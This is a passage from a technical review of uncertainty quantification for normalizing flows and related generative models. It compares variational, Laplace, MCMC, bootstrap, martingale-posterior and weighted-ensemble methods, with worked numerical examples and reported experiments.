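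The second piece of evidence is the autoencoder mentioned earlier, which has two latent dimensions and a tree with four leaves. One leaf generates images like 1, 2 and 7, another 3, 5 and 8, a third 4 and 9, and the last 0 and 6. The groups look sensible, since a 4 resembles a 9. But an autoencoder with a Gaussian prior can also place similar digits close together, and cutting its latent plane into four regions might give groups just as good. Xu and colleagues did not make that comparison. Four leaves also cannot separate ten digits. Even if every image went to the leaf described, labelling each leaf with its most common digit would be right only 40% of the time.

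*Tree Variational Autoencoders* (2023) provides a template for a stronger test. It scores a learned tree against known labels with several measures, including dendrogram purity. This measure takes two images of the same digit, finds the smallest branch that contains both, and calculates what share of that branch is the same digit. Averaged over many pairs, it tests the hierarchy as well as the final groups. On MNIST, a standard method that repeatedly merges similar clusters scores 63.7%. A Pólya tree would have to beat that figure with deeper trees and over several training runs.

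For tabular data, a test could use the measured variables directly. POWER records the time of day along with a household's electricity use, so a split might separate night from evening. A researcher could describe each of the top splits this way, check the descriptions on held-out data, and then retrain the flow to see whether splits with the same descriptions reappear.

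## How is a posterior over network weights approximated?

A distribution over the flow's weights would capture much of the variation that Xu and colleagues' tree leaves out. *Understanding Event-Generation Networks via Uncertainties* (Bellagente, Haußmann and colleagues, 2021) uses such a distribution, in a Bayesian normalizing flow, to put error bars on simulated particle collisions. The error bars come from an approximation to the posterior over the weights, and the choice of approximation can change their width several-fold.

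### A flow with uncertain weights

For simple test problems, Bellagente and colleagues used a flow with 20 coupling layers and about 75,000 weights. Their prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any fixed weights $\phi$, the flow gives an exact density, so the likelihood in Bayes' rule is exact.

Here variational inference looks for the simple distribution $q(\phi)$ over the weights that minimises

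$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[-\log p_u(u_n) + \log|\det J_T(u_n)|\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\big), \qquad u_n = T^{-1}(x_n).$$

With a Gaussian base, $-\log p_u(u_n)$ is half the squared distance of the latent point from the origin plus a constant, so it pulls the data towards the centre of the latent space. The log determinant opposes this pull, because a map that squeezes the data into a tiny latent region has to expand volume greatly in the other direction. The two terms add up to the usual training loss of a flow, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The Kullback–Leibler term keeps $q$ close to the prior and, as with the Beta distributions in a Pólya tree, stops training from shrinking $q$ to a single point.

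The penalty can be large. If $q$ gives a weight a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that weight adds 1.93 to the loss, and 75,000 such weights add about 145,000. One test density is a ramp, $2x$ in one direction and flat in the other. With 300,000 points, fitting the ramp instead of a flat density lowers the rest of the loss by only about 58,000. The loss is therefore lower when weights stay close to the prior, unless moving them improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

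Training uses batches of 512 points, so the programmer has to multiply each batch's log-likelihood by 300,000/512, or about 586. Without that factor, the posterior would be roughly 24 times too wide, about what 512 points alone would give.

One gets an error band by drawing a complete set of weights from $q$, computing the density at every $x$ of interest, and repeating. The mean of the resulting curves is the estimate, and their standard deviation at each $x$ is the error bar. Each curve must use the same draw at every $x$, since a curve pieced together from different draws would generally not integrate to one. For the distribution of a single variable, Bellagente and colleagues generate 100,000 to a million points from each of 30 to 50 sets of weights and compare the histograms. Fifty draws determine a standard deviation to about 10%, but only one or two of them lie beyond each end of a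 95% band, so the ends of the band are noisy.

On the ramp, the error bar was smallest near the middle, at $x \approx 0.45$, and grew towards both ends, whereas a histogram's error bar rises with the density. Bellagente and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the flow as a fit with a few parameters. A straight-line density on the unit interval must have the form $1 + a(x - \tfrac12)$. All such lines cross at $x = \tfrac12$, so uncertainty about the slope $a$ has no effect there. The error bar thus reflects which shapes the network fits easily. The flow could not reproduce the narrow Z boson peak in the collision data. It made the peak too wide, and its error bars did not cover the true density.

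### Mean-field variational inference

Bellagente and colleagues use the most common choice of $q$, the mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent. This only doubles the number of parameters, and each training step can use a single random draw of the weights.

The error comes from treating the weights as independent. Suppose the exact posterior gives two weights a standard deviation of 1 each and a correlation of −0.9, because the data determine their sum well and their difference poorly. The sum then has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the difference 1.95. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.44, so the sum and the difference both have a standard deviation of 0.62. The approximation is therefore somewhat underconfident about the sum and overconfident about the difference, whose standard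 deviation is about a third of the correct value.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that something similar happens to a network's output. Their theorem covers regression networks with one hidden layer of rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, then at any point between them that is closer to the origin than either, the output's variance under a mean-field Gaussian is at most the sum of the variances at the two points. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin, it cannot exceed about 0.14 near the origin, however large the exact posterior's uncertainty is there.

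The reason is easiest to see with the first layer's weights fixed. The output variance is then a constant plus a sum of terms $\operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,h_i(x)^2$, where $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Each term is convex in $x$, so the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. If the weights were correlated, their contributions to the output could cancel at the data points but not between them, but the independence assumption rules this out.

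Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers, a mean-field Gaussian can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance functions, but training did not find such solutions. On two clusters of points, the fitted standard deviation between the clusters was often ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from an approximation with the right uncertainty between the clusters, the usual loss removed it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more success with three hidden layers. After a search over settings that balance the prior against the data, the network had significant uncertainty between data regions, though still less than a long sampling run gives.

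The missing uncertainty can matter in practice. Foong and colleagues used each model to choose 50 points of a ship-propulsion dataset to label, one at a time, always taking the point with the most uncertain prediction. Always predicting the average would give a test error of 1. Exact inference, which is possible for an infinitely wide network, had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the points were chosen at random. Mean-field inference with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points, because it selected no points from some clusters that lay between others.

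The networks that compute a flow's scales and shifts are also regression functions, so a Bayesian flow could be too confident about the gaps between groups of data for the same reason, although the theorem does not cover densities.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, which Xu and colleagues compared with their tree, switches off random units during both training and prediction. It runs the network several times for each prediction and treats the variation between runs as uncertainty. It needs only one ordinary training run.

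*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that MC dropout's distribution over weights puts all its probability on a finite set of settings, four of them in a two-weight example, and depends on an arbitrary dropout rate. Consider a network with a single weight that estimates a mean whose true value is 2, with dropout switching the weight off in 10% of passes. With enough data, training settles on a weight of 2. The output is then 2 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.6 and does not shrink with more data. Foong and colleagues' result for networks with one hidden layer is stricter for dropout than for mean-field Gaussians. If dropout is not applied to the inputs, the output variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the larger of their variances.

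### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. Its covariance is the inverse of the loss's curvature, or how sharply the loss curves upwards around those weights. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the negative log-likelihood has its minimum at 0.7, where its second derivative is $10/(0.7 \times 0.3) = 47.6$. The approximate standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{47.6} = 0.145$, close to the exact posterior's 0.13. After 1,000 tosses the two almost match.

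A network with 100 million weights has a curvature matrix with $10^{16}$ entries, too many to store, so practitioners simplify it. Many keep only the diagonal, which ignores correlations between weights. In the two-weight example, this gives the same 0.44 as mean-field inference, and Foong and colleagues' theorem applies to it too. They note that MacKay, who applied the method to neural networks in 1992, found that he needed the full covariance to get more uncertainty away from the data. Many also treat only the last layer as uncertain, which leaves out any error in the earlier layers. Franssen and Szabó's coverage experiments showed how much that can matter. The approximation also describes the posterior only near one solution.

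### Sampling with Markov chains

A Markov chain Monte Carlo method moves through the space of weights by random steps, chosen so that the fraction of time it spends in each region matches that region's posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does this by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape that is lower where the posterior is higher. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the error those steps introduce. The distribution of the samples approaches the exact posterior if the chain runs long enough.

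Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran this method on modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using 512 of Google's AI chips. Each small step needs the gradient over the whole dataset, and one sample can take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the data. They could not save computation by taking larger steps, because the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 12.5% when they made the steps 50 times longer.

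To check convergence, they compared the variance within each chain with the variance across several chains. The ratio should be close to 1, and it was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. The chains mostly agreed on predictions, but the ratio was very large for some weights. Some disagreement about weights is harmless, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged. A layer of 32 units therefore has about $10^{35}$ equivalent arrangements. A Gaussian approximation with a single peak can ignore these copies without loss, but it also misses solutions that give different densities.

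The long runs predicted better than standard training or ensembles on ordinary test data, but surprisingly badly when the test data came from a shifted distribution. An accurate posterior therefore doesn't protect against a change in the data. Ensembles also matched the long runs' predictions more closely than standard variational inference did. Some earlier researchers had reported that posteriors predict better after artificial sharpening, but Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of this and attributed the earlier results largely to training on randomly altered copies of images. These experiments all used classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about density estimators.

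### What a prior on weights says about densities

All four approximations depend on the prior, and the usual Gaussian prior is hard to translate into a statement about densities. The simplest flow has one weight $w$ and multiplies a standard Gaussian draw by $e^w$. A prior on $w$ with standard deviation 1 then puts the standard deviation of the data between 0.14 and 7.1 with 95% probability, which is easy to understand and criticise. If we stack 20 such layers, each with its own weight and the same prior, the range becomes 0.00016 to 6,400, so the same prior on each weight now expresses a very different belief about the data.

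The problem is worse in real networks. Foong and colleagues report that under this standard prior, the outputs of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units have a prior standard deviation of about 1,000. Dividing the prior variance by the number of inputs to each layer keeps the outputs at a sensible size, but it does not specify how many peaks the density has or how heavy its tails are.

Bellagente and colleagues changed the width of their prior by several orders of magnitude and saw no significant effect on performance. Izmailov and colleagues found that the scale and shape of the prior mattered little to their networks' predictions, and concluded that the architecture matters more than the prior on the weights. These results make the choice of width less worrying, but they also mean that most of the prior belief about the density is implicit in the architecture, where it is even harder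 to interpret.

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Bayesian Normalising Flows*, made an early attempt at a readable prior. They model how the distribution of $y$ depends on some inputs $x$. A neural network reads $x$ and outputs the parameters of a one-dimensional flow made of several warps, each of the form

$$f(z) = z + \frac{\alpha\beta(z-\gamma)}{\alpha + |z-\gamma|}.$$

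Here $\gamma$ is the location of the warp and $\alpha$ sets its breadth. Setting $\beta = e^{\hat\beta} - 1$ makes the slope of $f$ at $\gamma$ equal to $e^{\hat\beta}$, so a single warp multiplies the density there by $e^{\hat\beta}$. For example, $\hat\beta = 0.7$ doubles the density at $\gamma$ and $\hat\beta = -0.7$ halves it. A prior on $\hat\beta$ with standard deviation 0.35 therefore expresses the belief that one warp will rarely change the density by more than a factor of two. As that standard deviation shrinks to zero, the model becomes Gaussian. Another setting scales the weights of the last layer, which controls how much the shape of the distribution can vary with $x$.

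On six small benchmark datasets, the version with five warps did best overall among the flexible Bayesian models they compared. But they fixed the posterior's variances instead of learning them, and chose some of those variances by performance on held-out data. Their method therefore protects against overfitting, but the posterior's width does not measure how much the data constrain the density. They also judge how similar two distributions are by how close their parameters are, which they call "dissatisfying" because two sets of warp parameters can be far apart and still give nearly the same density. The readable part also handles only one variable at a time. Flows that warp two variables at once failed on even simple two-dimensional densities, so for locations in a city they modeled one coordinate and then the other given the first.

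### When the training loss is not a likelihood

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, but diffusion and flow-matching models are trained on other objectives. A flow-matching network, for example, minimises the squared error of its predicted velocity. Computing the likelihood during training would require solving a differential equation for every data point at every step.

A common workaround replaces the negative log-likelihood in the variational formula with the flow-matching loss and multiplies the penalty by an adjustable factor $k$. For a true likelihood, this is the same as raising it to the power $1/k$ before applying Bayes' rule. With the 100 Gaussian draws and a very wide prior, the standard deviation of the mean would be $0.1\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.1 for $k = 1$ and 0.71 for $k = 50$. There, $k = 1$ is correct because the loss is a true negative log-likelihood. A squared velocity error has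 no such correct value, so the width of the band depends largely on the choice of $k$.

Bieringer and colleagues tried values from 1 to 50 on their ring-shaped distribution. Larger values gave smoother densities and wider bands but worse fits. Training took 75,000 to 250,000 passes through the data, compared with 2,500 for an ordinary model.

Their alternative trains a flow-matching model in the usual way, then starts a Markov chain from the fitted weights and computes the true likelihood at every step by solving the differential equation. This was feasible because the network had only 2,498 weights. But this method also has an adjustable setting, the amount of noise in each step, which they used to tune the width of the bands. An exactly corrected chain that ran long enough would give the same posterior whatever its step size, so bands that depend on the noise setting are not those of the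 exact posterior.

The loss of a diffusion model is closer to a likelihood. In *Jet Diffusion versus JetGPT*, Butter, Huetsch and colleagues (2023) derive it as an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, with a different weight for each noise level. Most engineers drop these weights in training. With 1,000 steps and the paper's noise schedule, the weight is about 0.60 at the least noisy step in the sum and 0.010 at the noisiest, so dropping the weights changes the balance between these two steps by a factor of about 60. For their Bayesian version, they kept the weights and saw no loss of performance. The weighted loss is still a bound on the likelihood, and a different bound would give a different posterior.

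### Uncertainty scores for single samples

For large image generators, researchers have mostly stopped trying to put an uncertainty band on the density and instead score individual samples. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, apply a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance to the last layer of a trained diffusion model. They draw five sets of weights and generate an image with each from the same starting noise. A pretrained image encoder turns the images into feature vectors, and the score measures how much those vectors vary. When they compared pixels instead, the score mostly reflected how cluttered the background was.

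Keeping the 10,000 images with the lowest uncertainty scores out of 12,000 generated reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, from 9.46 for a random selection to 7.89 on one model. An earlier method that measured uncertainty in pixels reached 9.16. The selected images were somewhat less varied, and two filters that don't use uncertainty picked realistic images more precisely. Scoring an image by generating five more takes 250 network evaluations on top of the usual 50, although a version with 25 additional evaluations kept most of the gain on another model.

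The score gives little information about the density. The curvature comes from the unweighted diffusion loss, so the size of the posterior has no fixed meaning, although ranking images may not need one. Images that look identical can also have vastly different densities. If one sampled network stretches each of an image's 3,072 coordinates by 1% more than another does, the images will look almost the same, but the density at the image falls by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

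de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing with Confidence*, avoid the extra samples. They multiply each weight of a flow-matching network by random noise, and small auxiliary networks learn how much noise to use for each input. Formulas then carry the mean and variance through the layers without sampling, so the method gets a variance for the velocity at every step of generating one sample. The extra computation was 0.3% on handwritten digits and 8% on crystal structures.

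In a two-dimensional checkerboard test, about 6% of the generated points landed outside the correct squares. A score based on how the variance changed over time identified these points about as well as five separately trained models. It reached 0.55 on a scale where random ranking gets 0.06 and perfect ranking gets 1. On the digits, the same score did no better than random ranking, at 0.04, while the five models reached 0.11. A classifier trained on examples of failures raised the new method's result to 0.09. De Kruiff and colleagues call their score calibrated, but these experiments test how well it ranks samples, not whether any stated probability is right.

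The score also does not measure uncertainty due to limited data. It closely follows how fast the learned flow expands or contracts, and even a perfect flow has places where nearby paths separate towards different outcomes. The loss averages the velocity error over the data instead of summing it, and the penalty's weight is 0.001 for both 500,000 checkerboard points and 60,000 digits. Unlike in an ordinary posterior, the balance between the error and the penalty stays the same as data accumulate, so more data would not by itself reduce the fitted noise.

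## Can uncertainty be had without a prior on the weights?

A prior on a network's weights is hard to interpret, and the resulting posterior is hard to compute. Several methods avoid both problems by resampling the data, reweighting them or simulating more, then measuring how much the fitted density changes. Another method trains a set of networks, freezes them, and applies classical statistics to the few coefficients that combine them.

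### Flow ensembles and the bootstrap

Efron's bootstrap draws $n$ points with replacement from the $n$ observed ones, refits the model, and repeats. In the earlier example with 100 draws from a Gaussian, the refitted means vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is the correct uncertainty. Training several models from different random starting weights is not a substitute. The Gaussian example has a single best mean, so every run would find it and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. Deep networks do reach different solutions from different starting weights, but the differences depend on the training procedure and need not match the uncertainty due to limited data.

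Berry and Meger (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, used both resampling and random starts. Their flows model the distribution of an output given an input, such as a robot's next state given its current state and action. To save memory, the five ensemble members share one network, and each uses its own fixed half of the hidden units.

They measure disagreement by the mutual information between the output and the choice of member,

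$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $p_m$ is the density from member $m$. Suppose one member predicts a uniform density from 0 to 1 and another a uniform density from 1 to 2. Each has entropy 0, and their average, uniform from 0 to 2, has entropy 0.69, so $I = 0.69$. If both members predict the uniform density from 0 to 2, the average is the same but $I = 0$. The subtraction thus removes the data spread. Mutual information also stays the same under an invertible change of variables, unlike a density value. But it cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 1.61 for five members, however little the data reveal.

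Berry and Meger tested the measure by letting each model choose its own training data. In every round, each ensemble received the 10 of 1,000 candidate inputs on which its members disagreed most, while a single flow chose inputs by total entropy, which favours noisy regions. On a test problem whose outputs fell on either of two branches, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution after 100 rounds was 0.14 and 0.18 for two versions of the flow ensemble, 1.51 for an ensemble of Gaussian networks and 1.07 for the single flow. The Gaussian networks did badly largely because they failed to fit both branches. The experiment included no flow that chose its inputs at random, so it can't show how much choosing by disagreement helped. It also used only the ranking of inputs, so it didn't test the size of the stated uncertainty.

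Their description of resampling raises a further doubt. In their general account of ensembles, each member draws a fresh sample with replacement at every training step. Over many steps, every member would see the whole dataset, and most of the variation due to limited data would disappear.

### Random shares and simulated prior data

The Bayesian bootstrap keeps all the data but gives each point a random share of the total probability, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. Eight of the ten points in the earlier example were in the left half, so the left half's probability has a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.12. Efron's bootstrap gives a standard deviation of 0.13. Neither bootstrap includes any prior information, which matters when there are few data.

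Lyddon, Walker and Holmes (2018), in *Nonparametric learning from Bayesian models with randomized objective functions*, add prior information in the form of simulated data. Their algorithm, the posterior bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw parameters from an ordinary posterior, which may be approximate, and simulate $T$ points $\tilde x_1, \ldots, \tilde x_T$ from the model with those parameters.
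2. Give every point, real or simulated, a random share $s_j$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 for each real point and $c/T$ for each simulated one.
3. Refit the model by maximising the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \log p_\phi(x_j) + \sum_{j=1}^{T} s_{n+j} \log p_\phi(\tilde x_j)$.
4. Repeat, and treat the refitted models as draws from a posterior.

The number $c$ sets how many real points the simulated data count as. With 100 real points and $c = 10$, the simulated data carry 9% of the total weight on average. As $c$ grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary Bayesian inference.

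Reweighting helps when the model is misspecified. In the earlier example of a Gaussian fitted to Laplace data, the ordinary posterior for the variance was too narrow. With $c = 0$, each refitted variance is a randomly weighted average of the squared data points, and these averages vary as much as the estimate itself varies from one dataset to another. In large samples, a 95% interval therefore contains the closest Gaussian's variance about 95% of the time. Lyddon and colleagues also prove that, to leading order in large samples, predictions with $c = 0$ are on average at least as good as those of the ordinary posterior. Reweighting still leaves the fitted Gaussian far from the true density at 0.

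The first step is a problem for a flow because it requires the posterior over weights that one hoped to avoid. *Scalable Nonparametric Sampling from Multimodal Posteriors with the Posterior Bootstrap* (2019) removes this requirement by drawing the simulated points directly from a distribution that expresses the analyst's prior beliefs. When the refitting problem has several optima, it restarts the search from random starting values.

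Ott and Williamson (2023), in *Nonparametric Posterior Normalizing Flows*, apply this kind of learning to flows, which tend to overfit small samples. Their prior is on observations, so people can understand it. For the hospital's blood tests, a doctor could supply simulated patients with results in textbook ranges, which is far easier than choosing a prior for 400,000 weights. An exact version would train a flow for every posterior draw, but they use a scalable approximation. They report that it can improve both generalisation and uncertainty quantification.

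Simulated data do not fully prevent overfitting, because a very flexible flow can keep nearly all its probability near the simulated points and still put a narrow spike of density on each real point.

### Simulating the unseen data

With infinitely many data points, we would know the density exactly. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, therefore treat uncertainty about a density as uncertainty about the data nobody has seen. *Quasi-Bayes meets Vines* (2024) explains ordinary Bayesian uncertainty in the same way, as a result of filling in missing observations. The algorithm, called predictive resampling, needs only a rule for predicting the next data point and updating that prediction:

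1. Fit a predictive distribution $P_n$ to the $n$ observed points.
2. Draw a point from $P_n$, treat it as real, and update the prediction to $P_{n+1}$.
3. Continue until the prediction settles down, for instance after 5,000 simulated points, and record the final density.
4. Return to $P_n$ and repeat, perhaps 1,000 times.

The recorded densities are draws from the martingale posterior, and their spread at each $x$ gives a band.

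For this to work, simulated data must not shift the prediction on average. If $P_i(y)$ is the predicted probability of a value at or below $y$ after $i$ points, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_i(y) \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}\big] = P_{i-1}(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale, which gives the method its name. The property guarantees that the predictions converge and that the average of the limits is the original $P_n$.

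The ten points provide a small example. Let the rule be to pick one of the existing points at random and add a copy of it. The probability that the first simulated point falls in the left half is 0.8. The left half's share then becomes 9/11 with probability 0.8 and 8/11 with probability 0.2, and the average is

$$0.8 \times \frac{9}{11} + 0.2 \times \frac{8}{11} = 0.8,$$

so the condition holds. This is a Pólya urn again, and in the long run the left half's share follows Beta(8, 2), exactly as in the Bayesian bootstrap.

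If the predictions come from an ordinary Bayesian model, the algorithm reproduces that model's posterior, by a theorem Doob proved in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean. The posterior mean is 1.84. If the first simulated point is 3, the posterior mean moves to 1.94, and later points move it less and less. After 1,000 simulated points, the means from separate runs have a standard deviation of 0.300, close to the exact posterior's 0.302.

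A kernel density estimator violates the condition. Each simulated point is drawn from the smoothed density and then gets its own kernel, which smooths the density again. With kernels of standard deviation 0.5, starting with 100 points and simulating until there are 10,000 would raise the expected variance of the density from 1 to about 2.1, without any new real data.

### A rule for densities, and its step size

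Picking existing points produces spikes, so Fong and colleagues use a smooth update for densities. If $p_i$ is the current density and $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the next density is

$$p_{i+1}(y) = \big[1 - \alpha_{i+1} + \alpha_{i+1}\, c_\rho\big(P_i(y), V\big)\big]\, p_i(y).$$

Here $V$ is the fraction of the distribution below the simulated point. The factor $c_\rho$ is the density of a Gaussian copula, which describes how two uniform variables depend on each other. It is large where $P_i(y)$ is close to $V$ and small elsewhere, so the density rises near the simulated point. The average of $c_\rho$ over $V$ is 1, so the condition holds. The correlation $\rho$ controls smoothness, and Fong and colleagues choose the value with which the model best predicts each data point from the previous ones.

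The step size $\alpha_i$ controls the width of the band. An earlier proposal, $\alpha_i = 1/(i+1)$, estimates the density well but underestimates the uncertainty. Fong and colleagues use $(2 - 1/i)/(i+1)$, which nearly doubles each step and so roughly doubles the width. They derive it from a Dirichlet process mixture by assuming, for simplicity, that every data point has its own cluster. A good fit to the data does not guarantee a good band, because two step sizes can predict about equally well but imply very different uncertainty.

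They tested the method on 50 and then 200 points from a known mixture of two Gaussians. The true density lay largely inside the 95% bands, which resembled those of a Dirichlet process mixture. They used only one dataset of each size, so this did not test coverage. On the 82 galaxy velocities, the new method most often found four peaks, while the Dirichlet process mixture most often found five. The new method drew 1,000 densities in 2 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the mixture.

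The rule's result depends on the order of the data, so Fong and colleagues average over ten random orders. The initial fit also takes a number of operations proportional to $n^2 d$ for $n$ observations and $d$ variables, which would be about $10^{13}$ for the POWER dataset.

### Flows and density-based clusters

Bariletto and Walker (2026), in *Scalable posterior uncertainty for density-based clustering*, apply predictive resampling to normalizing flows. They train a flow once, draw a point $Y_k$ from it, and take one gradient step that makes this point more probable:

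$$\phi_k = \phi_{k-1} + \frac{\eta_0}{n+k-1}\, \nabla_\phi \log p_{\phi}(Y_k)\Big|_{\phi=\phi_{k-1}}.$$

When points are drawn from the model itself, the gradient is zero on average, so the weights stay the same on average and satisfy the martingale condition. The density is a nonlinear function of the weights and need not satisfy it, so the average of the sampled densities can differ from the trained density.

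The constant $\eta_0$ sets the width of the posterior. For 100 draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, $\eta_0 = 1$ gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for the mean, which is correct, and $\eta_0 = 0.1$ gives 0.01. If the data had standard deviation 5, the correct answer would be 0.5, but $\eta_0 = 1$ would give 0.02. The right value depends on the curvature of the likelihood, which Bariletto and Walker say is infeasible to use for networks of this size. Instead, they start with a step of the same order as the one used in training and adjust it for numerical stability. Their theorems show that, under certain conditions, the posterior contracts around the true density for any fixed $\eta_0$, so they don't establish that the width is right.

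Their method finds clusters, which they define as connected regions where the density exceeds some level. In practice, they compute the density at every data point, keep the points above the level, and link any two that are close together. Each linked group is a cluster. They repeat this for every sampled density to see how often two points end up in the same cluster. On 5,000 points from two noisy rings, the uncertainty was highest for points between the rings.

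Clusters of this kind are properties of the density, so two flows with the same density yield the same clusters even if their latent coordinates differ. This avoids the identifiability problem of clusters in a latent space. But both the density levels and the clusters depend on the units.

For images of the digits 3 and 8, Bariletto and Walker first compressed each image to 24 numbers with an autoencoder, then ran a more robust clustering algorithm on 500 sampled densities. Most samples had two clusters and a smaller share had one. The pairs of images whose grouping was most uncertain included 3s with nearly closed loops. Training, sampling and clustering took 4 minutes and 24 seconds on one graphics processor. They trained the autoencoder once, so the uncertainty does not include how another encoding would rearrange the images. In 27,112 bone marrow cells, the method divided the neutrophils,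 which were annotated as a single cell type, into about seven groups. Neutrophils mature in six recognised stages, which makes the division plausible but does not confirm it.

In *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation*, Li and Wade (2026) use the copula update and label points below the density level as noise. In one test, 160 points formed a ring and 90 were noise. Their method found one cluster and 73 noise points, whereas a mixture of Gaussians split the data into seven clusters. But summarising the same posterior draws with a different measure of error split the ring into three, so the reported clusters depend on the summary as well as the posterior. For two overlapping Gaussian groups, they report both plausible answers, with 88% of the posterior on one merged cluster and 12% on two. Their method can also average over a range of density levels, but the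 analyst must choose the range.

### Wifi ensembles

Benevedes and Thaler take a different approach, which gives confidence intervals instead of a posterior. They estimate the ratio of two densities, $r(x) = a(x)/b(x)$, from samples of each. If $b$ is a known density, multiplying the ratio by it gives an estimate of $a$. Their model, a $w_i f_i$ or "wifi" ensemble, is a weighted sum of trained networks $f_i$:

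$$\log r(x) \approx g(x) = \sum_{i} w_i f_i(x).$$

They train the networks on one dataset and freeze them. On a second dataset, they choose the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\big\langle e^{-g(x)} - g(x) - 1 \big\rangle_a + \big\langle e^{g(x)} + g(x) - 1 \big\rangle_b,$$

where the brackets denote averages over the samples from $a$ and $b$. This loss is convex in the weights, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. These weights multiply whole networks and are few in number, unlike the weights inside each network.

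Fitting the weights used to average several networks helps because the networks' errors can cancel. Suppose the true log ratio is $0.2x$, and two networks have learned $0.2x + 0.05x^2$ and $0.2x - 0.02x^2$. Their plain average is wrong by $0.015x^2$, while weights of 2/7 on the first and 5/7 on the second cancel the errors exactly.

The fitted weights have covariance $C = V^{-1}UV^{-1}$, where $V$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $U$ is the covariance of its first derivatives. This has the same form as the earlier variance formula for misspecified models. The variance of $\log r(x)$ is $\sum_{i,j} f_i(x)\,C_{ij}\,f_j(x)$. With the single function $f(x) = x$ and 25,000 points from each density, $V$ is about 2 and $U$ is about $8/25{,}000$, so the slope of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.009.

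The confidence intervals rest on two assumptions. Some choice of weights must reproduce the true log ratio exactly, and the networks must already be fixed when the weights are fitted, which is why the method uses separate datasets. Benevedes and Thaler acknowledge that real networks will almost never meet the first assumption exactly, but the intervals still work if the remaining error is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

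To test this, they used two Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, whose log ratio is exactly $0.2x$. They trained ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 small networks, ten times for each size. For every trained ensemble, they drew 300 new datasets of 25,000 points per Gaussian, refitted the weights, and checked whether the interval at one random $x$ contained the true log ratio. The small ensembles were overconfident, but with 16 networks the coverage matched the stated level. At the 68% level, the coverage measured for each trained ensemble has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which averaging over the ten trainings reduces. Averaging over $x$ can hide regions where the coverage is too high or too low.

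They then used the ratio to estimate what fraction of a mixed sample came from the first Gaussian. The intervals had close to the stated coverage for all six fractions they tried, from 1% to 50%. An ensemble with equal weights and no uncertainty in the ratio was overconfident at every fraction.

The harder test used simulated jets, the sprays of particles that a quark or gluon produces in a collision. The true density ratio is unknown here, so the researchers could check only the estimated quark fraction. Each training used 20,000 jets, and each mixed sample had 10,000. Coverage became accurate at 32 networks, provided each network trained on its own bootstrap resample. Splitting the data into 32 parts, which had worked for the Gaussians, left each network only about 625 jets and gave clearly worse coverage. The equal-weight ensemble was biased, and the size and direction of the bias changed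 from one training to the next. The fitted weights were far from equal, and some were negative.

Adding more networks does not always help, because the formula assumes many more data points than networks. When the ensemble is too large, its errors grow again.

### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | In place of a prior on the weights | What sets the width | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
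| Flow ensemble | Nothing explicit, only the architecture and training procedure | Resampling and random starts | One training per member, or one shared network |
| Nonparametric posterior | Simulated data that count as $c$ points | Random shares of the data | One refit per draw |
| Martingale posterior with copulas | A starting density and an update rule | The step sizes $\alpha_i$ | An initial fit that grows as $n^2$, then thousands of quick updates per draw |
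| Martingale posterior for flows | One trained flow | The constant $\eta_0$ | One training, then thousands of gradient steps per draw |
| Wifi ensemble | Trained networks that can combine into the true log ratio | The variation of the data, through the formula for $C$ | One training per network and one small fit |

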